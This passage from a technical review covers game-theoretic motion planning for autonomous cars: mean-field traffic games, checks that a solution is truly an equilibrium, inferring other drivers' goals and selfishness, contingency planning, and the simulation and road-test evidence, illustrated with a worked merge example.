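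In numerical examples, Wang and colleagues' controller overtook strategically, merged cooperatively and chose safe gaps. It can also make cars minimise their combined cost instead of their own. Because of the split, the cars' predictions of one another may not match their actual plans. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier lane-change game of this kind used receding-horizon control instead of computing an equilibrium. They add that no one measured how far the approximate solution was from the original game for any of the game-based controllers they review.

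### Replacing cars with traffic density

In a mean-field game, which is used for very large numbers of cars, each car responds to the density of traffic instead of to individual neighbours. The density ρ(x, t) describes how crowded the road is at position x and time t, and the cars' speeds determine how it changes.

For speed control in a single lane, Huang and colleagues assume that the cars are interchangeable, that all have the same cost function, and that this cost depends only on a car's own speed and the density where it is. They first spread each car over a short window of road, so that the density varies smoothly. Then they let the number of cars and the length of the road grow together while the window shrinks relative to the road. In the limit, one car's effect on the density vanishes, and two equations describe the whole game:

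∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0, starting from a known ρ(x, 0)

−∂V/∂t = minimum over v of [ f(v, ρ) + v ∂V/∂x ], with V(x, T) known.

The first equation is the continuity equation, which holds because cars neither appear nor vanish. If more cars enter a stretch of road than leave it, the density there rises. The second is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation for one typical car, where V is the car's value function, f is its running cost, and v is its speed, between zero and the speed limit. The minimizing speed is u(x, t), which is then used in the first equation.

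The continuity equation runs forwards from the current traffic, and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. At equilibrium, the density that cars anticipate matches the density their speeds produce. Huang and colleagues solve both equations together with Newton's method, first on a coarse grid and then on finer ones. Their grid of 120 positions and 480 time steps has about 173,000 unknowns, and that number stays the same whether the road carries 50 cars or 5,000.

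In one simulation, cars start bunched together on a circular road. They anticipate the jam, so they slow down well before reaching it and speed up as soon as they leave it, and the jam quickly disperses. In a standard traffic model, where speed depends only on the present density, a shock wave forms and lasts to the end of the simulation.

### From density back to individual cars

A real car needs a speed, which the solution supplies directly. Car i drives at

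vi(t) = u(xi(t), t),

the equilibrium speed for its present position and time. These speeds would be an exact equilibrium only with infinitely many cars, so Huang and colleagues measure the error with a finite number. They hold all cars but one to the computed speeds, find the remaining car's best reply by solving an ordinary control problem, and record how much it would save by switching. They repeat this for every car. The largest saving is the ε for which the speeds form an ε-equilibrium.

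The test used 21, 41, 61, 81 and 101 cars and two cost functions. With 21 cars, the costs were already close to those of the best replies, and the error fell as the number of cars rose, both for the worst-off car and on average. The smoothing window probably explains part of this fall. It covers about a tenth of the road, so it contains about two cars on average when there are 21 and about ten when there are 101. In the smaller game, the density a car responds to therefore comes largely from the car itself.

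The error provably vanishes when the cost is the sum of a speed term and a separate density term, which makes the game a potential game. For general costs, the only evidence is numerical, and it is not known whether the original game always has an equilibrium to approximate.

### Why a merge needs individuals

The mean-field method suits dense traffic because each car has many similar neighbours and no single one matters much. In a three-car merge, each car can substantially affect the other two, so a planner that treats its own effect on them as negligible leaves out the interaction that the game is meant to model.

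The solution also cannot represent cars changing order, which is the main thing to decide at a merge. Because u(x, t) gives one speed for each position and time, two cars that start in different places never swap. A car in this model also responds only to the density ahead of it, not to traffic behind, so a mean-field planner would leave out C's effect on B.

*Dynamic Driving and Routing Games for Autonomous Vehicles on Networks* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to road networks, where cars choose routes as well as speeds. On a small test network, the cars' overall costs were lower than in a conventional traffic-assignment model. Adding a road could still make everyone's journey more costly under some conditions, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Cars that arrive at a busy junction join a queue that takes up no road space and leave it after a delay, which replaces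 the negotiation over who goes first. Di and Shi describe the same trade-off across traffic research, where models of individual vehicles do not scale to large mixed flows and models of the flow lose the detail of how vehicles interact.

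## Checking the solution against the equilibrium conditions and real drivers

Most game solvers stop when their answer stops changing, or when the gradient of each car's cost with respect to its own controls is close to zero. Neither condition proves that the answer is an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium predicts the other drivers' behavior badly if they want something the model left out or have settled on a different equilibrium of the same game.

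### Holding the other cars fixed

A solution can be checked directly against the definition of a Nash equilibrium by fixing the other cars' plans at the solver's answer, re-optimising one car's plan within the rules, and measuring how much its objective improves. If no car can improve its objective this way, the plans are an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues applied this test to their mean-field speeds.

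The result of the check depends on how widely the tester searches. Take the merge in which the cars must end at least 4 m apart, and suppose a solver returns 1 m/s for A and 7 m/s for B, which puts B exactly 4 m in front. Driver B would prefer to go slower and driver A faster, but either small change would break the 4 m rule, so a local search finds no improvement for either driver. A wider search finds that B could slow down by 1 m/s and finish behind A, which cuts B's cost from 98 to 66. The solver's answer is therefore only a local equilibrium.

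*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) builds the wider search into the solver. Each robot has a graph of short drivable motions. An outer search combines these into joint paths, and an inner search looks for a better path for one robot while the others keep theirs. If it finds one, the solver discards the joint path and all its extensions. The method finds equilibria in seconds for intersections, merges and overtaking. However, the inner search only considers alternatives that take the same number of steps and end in the same state, so it would miss an improvement like B's, which comes from ending up somewhere else.

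Testing a feedback equilibrium also requires holding B's rule fixed, rather than B's actions, while re-optimising A. In the merge with a second decision halfway, the feedback equilibrium has B adding 2.10 m/s and then 2.52 m/s. If the tester freezes those two values and re-optimises A, A appears to save 0.05, but the saving isn't real because B's rule would have made it react to A's change.

### Counting signs to rule out false equilibria

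Another check takes less computation and detects a common failure of the Newton solvers. They look for points where the slope of every driver's cost is zero, but the slope is also zero where a driver's cost is at a maximum.

Suppose A and B reach the merge exactly level. Each car's cost is 2u² for comfort, where u is its change in speed, plus a closeness penalty of k exp(−x'²/2), where x' = uA − uB. If both hold their speed, the slope of each car's cost with respect to its own u is zero, because speeding up and slowing down would reduce the closeness equally. A solver can stop there, with the cars side by side. With k = 10, A's cost is then 10, and A could reduce it to 7.67 by speeding up or slowing down by 1.35 m/s. With k = 3, comfort outweighs closeness and holding speed is A's best reply.

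The curvature of A's cost distinguishes the two cases, but only in the directions that A can actually move. Speed and lead are separate variables in these solvers, and the dynamics tie them together. Zhang and Tsiotras, in their inertia-corrected Newton solver, check this without working out the permitted directions one by one. For each car they build the matrix

K = [ H Aᵀ ; A 0 ],

where H holds the second derivatives of that car's cost, including the terms for its constraints, and A holds the slopes of the dynamics and of every limit the car is touching. If the car has d variables and t such constraints, and no constraint duplicates another, the point passes when K has exactly d positive eigenvalues, t negative ones and none equal to zero. This count of signs is the matrix's inertia.

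Computing eigenvalues is slow, so the solver factorises K into a product with a diagonal matrix in the middle. The diagonal entries, called pivots, have the same signs as the eigenvalues. In the example, A has two variables (its speed and the lead) and one constraint, so the test requires two positive pivots and one negative.

| Closeness penalty k | Pivots | Signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4, −10, −0.15 | one positive, two negative | fails |
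| 3 | 4, −3, 0.083 | two positive, one negative | passes |

The second row passes even though H has a negative entry, because the comfort cost outweighs it in the only direction the dynamics allow. In a 20-step game with four state numbers and two controls per car, each car has 120 variables and 80 dynamics constraints. If a car is at no other limit, its test must therefore give 120 positive signs and 80 negative ones.

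When a car fails the check during the search, the solver adds a large enough number to the diagonal of H to correct the count, then takes its Newton step with the altered matrix. In the first row, any number above 3 is enough. Zhang and Tsiotras use repeated halving to find nearly the smallest number that works. The usual shortcut multiplies a trial number by ten until it works, which can overshoot almost tenfold and shrink the step. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the correction pushes the search away from false equilibria when the cars influence one another only weakly, but there is no such proof for strong influence.

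The tests ran the solver on 100 random merges and 100 random intersections for each number of cars. The correction clearly raised the share of converged answers that passed the check, but crowded merges still took up to ten starting guesses to bring that share to 98% or more. Checking and correcting added almost no run time at intersections and a modest amount in merges.

In the physical test with four miniature race cars, the 20-step plans typically took under 130 ms to compute, and a separate controller in each car followed its path at 100 updates a second. The cars overtook, weaved and raced side by side without collisions. Zhang and Tsiotras repeated the race from several starting positions but do not report how many plans passed the check on the track.

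The certificate covers only small changes of plan. The pair of 1 and 7 m/s passes automatically because the gap rule leaves neither driver any small change to make, yet dropping back would improve B's objective by 32. A planner with time to spare should also test larger changes.

### Working out what the other driver wants

All the calculations so far assume that B's cost is known. Solving an inverse game means starting from observed driving and looking for the cost functions that would make that driving an equilibrium.

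If A adds 1.5 m/s in the original merge and sees B add 1.5 m/s instead of the expected 2.5, A can estimate B's comfort weight w. B's best response is (6 + uA)/(1 + w), so the observation gives w = 4, and B seems to dislike changing speed twice as much as A assumed. But B would also add 1.5 m/s with the usual comfort weight of 2 if B wanted to finish 1 m ahead instead of 4 m. A can distinguish the two explanations only by choosing a different speed change. If A adds 3 m/s, B would add 1.8 m/s under the first explanation and 2 m/s under the second.

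Khakpour and colleagues ran into this problem with real traffic. They fitted ten numbers to each vehicle recorded at four intersections in Washington, D.C., including weights for speed, comfort and following distance and a delay of up to 3 s in perceiving other cars. The recordings did not determine the weight on avoiding predicted conflicts or the weight on steering effort. When the fitted drivers met in simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% of those conflicts ended in a collision. The collisions stopped after they set the two weights from safety and comfort targets and made the barrier around each vehicle stiffer. Evidently, we can learn little from ordinary driving about how much people care about avoiding a crash, since they rarely come close to one.

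A planner also needs its estimate within about a second. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, train a neural network for this. It takes the last second of every vehicle's movement, and a map if available, and returns four weights for each driver: distance to the goal, closeness to others, lane keeping and control effort. They trained it on 500 example trajectories, using the same kind of model of imperfect drivers as Sadigh.

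A second solver then finds an approximate feedback equilibrium for those weights. It uses the same repeated linear-quadratic approximation as ILQGames, but penalises strategies for deviating from a reference behaviour. The penalty grows up to tenfold as a vehicle nears an obstacle or another vehicle, so the planner stays closest to the reference where a mistake would be worst.

Knowing the other driver's goals may still not be enough, because that driver is acting on a guess about everyone else's goals. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) simulates two cars that deadlock because they both want the same lane and each has a wrong idea of where the other is heading. Ordinary inverse games assume that both cars know each other's goals, so no choice of goals explains the deadlock. The level-2 method estimates each car's goal and what each car believes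 about the other's goal, and it recovers the mismatch between the two. However, several sets of beliefs can explain the same driving, and in one run the method settled on a set that accounted for the deadlock but was wrong.

### How selfish the other driver is

One number can capture much of the variation between drivers. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow it from social psychology, where researchers measure how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. A driver's social value orientation is an angle φ, and the driver maximises

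cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward.

An angle of zero describes a purely selfish driver. At 45° both drivers' rewards count equally, at 90° only the other driver's reward counts, and at −45° the driver wants to do better than the other. The next table applies the formula to the original merge, with A selfish throughout.

| B's orientation | uA, uB | Final lead | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
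| Competitive, −45° | 2.0, 4.0 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Selfish, 0° | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| Prosocial, 45° | 1.2, 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.64 | 36.48 |
| Altruistic, 90° | 0, −2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 72 |

A prosocial B has a slightly lower cost than a selfish B, because A races less in response. A competitive B does worse than a selfish B on its own objective and nearly doubles A's cost.

Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward terms from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. To estimate a driver's angle, their algorithm predicts a path for each of many candidate angles and gives more weight to those whose paths lie closest to the one the driver took, repeating this as the cars move. The estimate is only informative while the cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose angle was set to 80°, the estimate was vague at first, converged quickly as the gap closed, and drifted away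 again after the merge.

They then predicted 92 recorded merges onto the highway. Modeling the merges as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared position error by 5% compared with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Choosing the best fixed angle for each driver reduced the error by 18%, and re-estimating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

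Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the drivers' preferences, and only a fifth from treating them as players in a game. The fixed angles were also fitted with hindsight, using the whole interaction. The moving angle is a better guide to what a planner could achieve, but it may reflect more than selfishness. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked selfish, then prosocial about three seconds later when dropping back, then selfish again once the other car had merged. A change that fast is more likely a change of plan than of character, but the model can only represent it as a change in the angle. Across the data, merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

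### Two correct answers that do not match

Even if A knows B's cost exactly and every check passes, the cars can still collide in the merge with a required gap if the two drivers follow different equilibria. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, a 2025 paper, shows the same failure in a chase where the pursuer plans for an evader that turns right at the boundary, while the evader has planned to turn left.

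Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, use other players' movements to infer which equilibrium they have chosen. Suppose A initially thinks the two passing orders are equally likely. B would hold its speed if it meant to let A go first, and add 5 m/s if it meant to go first. A sees B add 1 m/s, and B's speed typically strays from its plan by about 2 m/s. Bayes' rule then gives an 87% probability that B means to let A go first. A second such observation raises the probability to 98%.

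With steering, nobody can list the equilibria in advance, so the planner samples them:

1. Run ILQGames from many random starting strategies, and keep each solution as a candidate with equal weight.
2. At each time step, update every candidate to the cars' new positions and compare its prediction with what the others actually did.
3. Raise the weight of candidates that predicted well, and merge those that have become the same.
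4. Play the robot's part in the candidate with the highest weight.

Peters and colleagues tested this on a robot crossing paths with people in open space. With two players they found two equilibria, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. With three players they found eight. Six of these differed in the order of passing, and in the other two everyone curved around the middle in the same direction. These two had the lowest costs for every player.

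In 100 simulations with three players, the robot that inferred the equilibrium had lower costs than one that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it, and the other players' costs were lower too. The inferring robot also predicted the others' paths much better in the middle of the 10 s horizon, when the players settle who passes whom. The robot's advantage was larger with five players, since a random pick is then less likely to match the others' equilibrium. But updating one candidate took 131 ms with five players, compared with under 2 ms with three, and a five-player planning step averaged 3.2 s on a single processor thread.

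The method assumes that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium and that only the robot has to infer which one. It can also recognise only equilibria reached from one of the random starts.

Automated cars could avoid guessing by sharing a rule for choosing an equilibrium. Engle and colleagues have the solver return the equilibrium with the lowest value of an overall objective, such as the weighted sum of everyone's costs. If both cars in the merge choose the equilibrium with the lowest unweighted sum, each selects 1 m/s for A and −1 m/s for B, with A in front and a total cost of 68. By changing the weights, Engle and colleagues obtained four different equilibria for one three-robot merge, from an aggressive cut between two robots to an overcautious wait. The rule works only between cars that use the same weights, and human drivers haven't agreed to any.

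### Planning for several intentions at once

A car needs time to infer what the other driver intends, and it must keep driving in the meantime. A contingency game lets it postpone choosing a path by planning one for each possible intention. All the paths must begin with the same controls, and they split only when the car expects to know which intention is real.

Suppose the merge has a second decision halfway through, and A thinks B is equally likely to hold its speed or add 5 m/s. To keep the arithmetic short, B doesn't react to A. A chooses its first-half speed at the start and its second-half speed once B's choice is clear. It must end 4 m ahead if B holds its speed and 4 m behind if B speeds up. The table gives A's discomfort cost over both halves.

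| A's speed in the first half | If B holds speed | If B adds 5 m/s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, betting that B holds speed | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| −1 m/s, betting that B goes first | 26 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.5 m/s, keeping both open | 12.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The third plan is never the best in hindsight, but it avoids the heavily penalized corrections. As A grows more confident, the best first move shifts towards the bet. At the 87% confidence inferred earlier, A would start at 1.6 m/s.

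Earlier contingency games used one branching time for all uncertainty. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, point out that a nearby pedestrian usually shows their intention before a distant one does. Their planner can branch several times. To estimate each branching time, it simulates how its beliefs would sharpen under each possible intention and takes the latest of the resulting times.

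The number of games to solve multiplies with each uncertain road user. Two people with two possible intentions each make four games, and four people make 16. The solver brings the games' solutions together in rounds. In each round, it solves the games separately and in parallel, averages the car's early controls over the games the car cannot yet tell apart, and adds a rising penalty to each game for departing from that average.

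The main test had a robot pass two people, one behind the other, whose intentions became clear at different times. In 100 simulations, the planner with several branching times passed both people safely in 94, compared with 66 for the single-branch version. In the 62 runs where both planners succeeded, the objective it minimizes was 15% lower and its controls changed 26% less from step to step. Average solving time per step fell from 1.72 s to 0.46 s, which is still longer than the simulation's 0.2 s time step, so the planner would not yet run in real time in this test.

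Most failures happened when the second person followed closely behind the first. Sometimes the robot stopped at the edge of the danger zone with no safe way forward. In other runs the rounds ended before the answers agreed, and the robot came too close. A highway test with four uncertain vehicles took a median of 2.14 s per step. Lechardoy and colleagues describe the results as candidate equilibria because the method doesn't guarantee that they pass the deviation test.

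### Evidence from simulations, recordings and cars

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the simulated drivers usually play the same game the planner is solving. In the tests by Peters and colleagues, the simulated humans follow equilibria of that game. In the tests by Lechardoy and colleagues, each simulated human has one of the intentions on the robot's list. Such tests show that a method works if its model of people is right.

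They can also show whether solving a game works better than predicting first and then planning. Liu and colleagues ran 50 trials of each scene, and the table below lists the number of collisions. The predict-then-plan system assumed that everyone else would keep their current velocity.

| Scene | Feedback game with learned weights | Open-loop Nash solver | Predict-then-plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swapping places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
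| Four agents swapping places | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Twenty agents swapping places | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Five cars at a ramp merge | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The learned game did best at the merge, where cars had to react to one another at speed. The open-loop game solver did worse than the system without a game in two of the four scenes, so adding a game doesn't always improve a planner. Fifty trials is also a small sample, since a planner that crashes in one merge out of 20 would still get through 50 without a collision about 8% of the time. Constant velocity is a weak forecast by current standards. The gain in lane changes that Distelzweig and colleagues report in *Driving is a Game* is stronger evidence, because they measured it against the best existing planners.

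Khakpour and colleagues tested their game model on recorded traffic by predicting the paths of 96 vehicles not used in fitting. They gave the model only each vehicle's starting state and route, as a traffic simulator would. The mean position error was 7.42 m, compared with 1.00 m when they fitted each vehicle's own parameters to its recorded path. In ten-fold cross-validation, the model's error was 3.61 m lower than that of SUMO, a standard traffic simulator, and 0.93 m lower than that of a driver model learned by inverse reinforcement learning.

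The most informative comparison is with two variants of the same model that differ only in how the drivers are linked. The error rose by 0.33 m when each driver planned independently and by 0.32 m when all drivers minimised a shared cost. Modelling the equilibrium therefore reduces the error by roughly 4%, close to the 5% that Schwarting and colleagues found on a highway with a different measure. Both gains are real but small, and the forecast depends more on what drivers want than on whether they are in equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to resolve conflicts in a simulator and do not claim that drivers solve games.

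*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, lists strong assumptions about rationality among the main limits of Nash models for driving. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that researchers still lack basic knowledge of how drivers negotiate continuously through their movements and signals such as the horn. Recordings alone can't supply this knowledge, because a recorded driver has already responded to whatever happened that day and will not respond to a planner's new idea, such as edging over to open a gap.

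Driving simulators let people respond to an automated car, as in the 2016 user study by Sadigh and colleagues, but without the dangers of a real road. Miniature cars add real tyres, delays and tracking errors. The four-car race is good evidence that a certified planner can run fast enough. Because one planner drove all four cars, the race is not evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar drivers.

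Tests with full-size cars and human drivers give the most direct evidence, but this evidence is also the scarcest. The two closed-track runs by Naidja and colleagues did not include a contested gap, the situation the game is meant to resolve.
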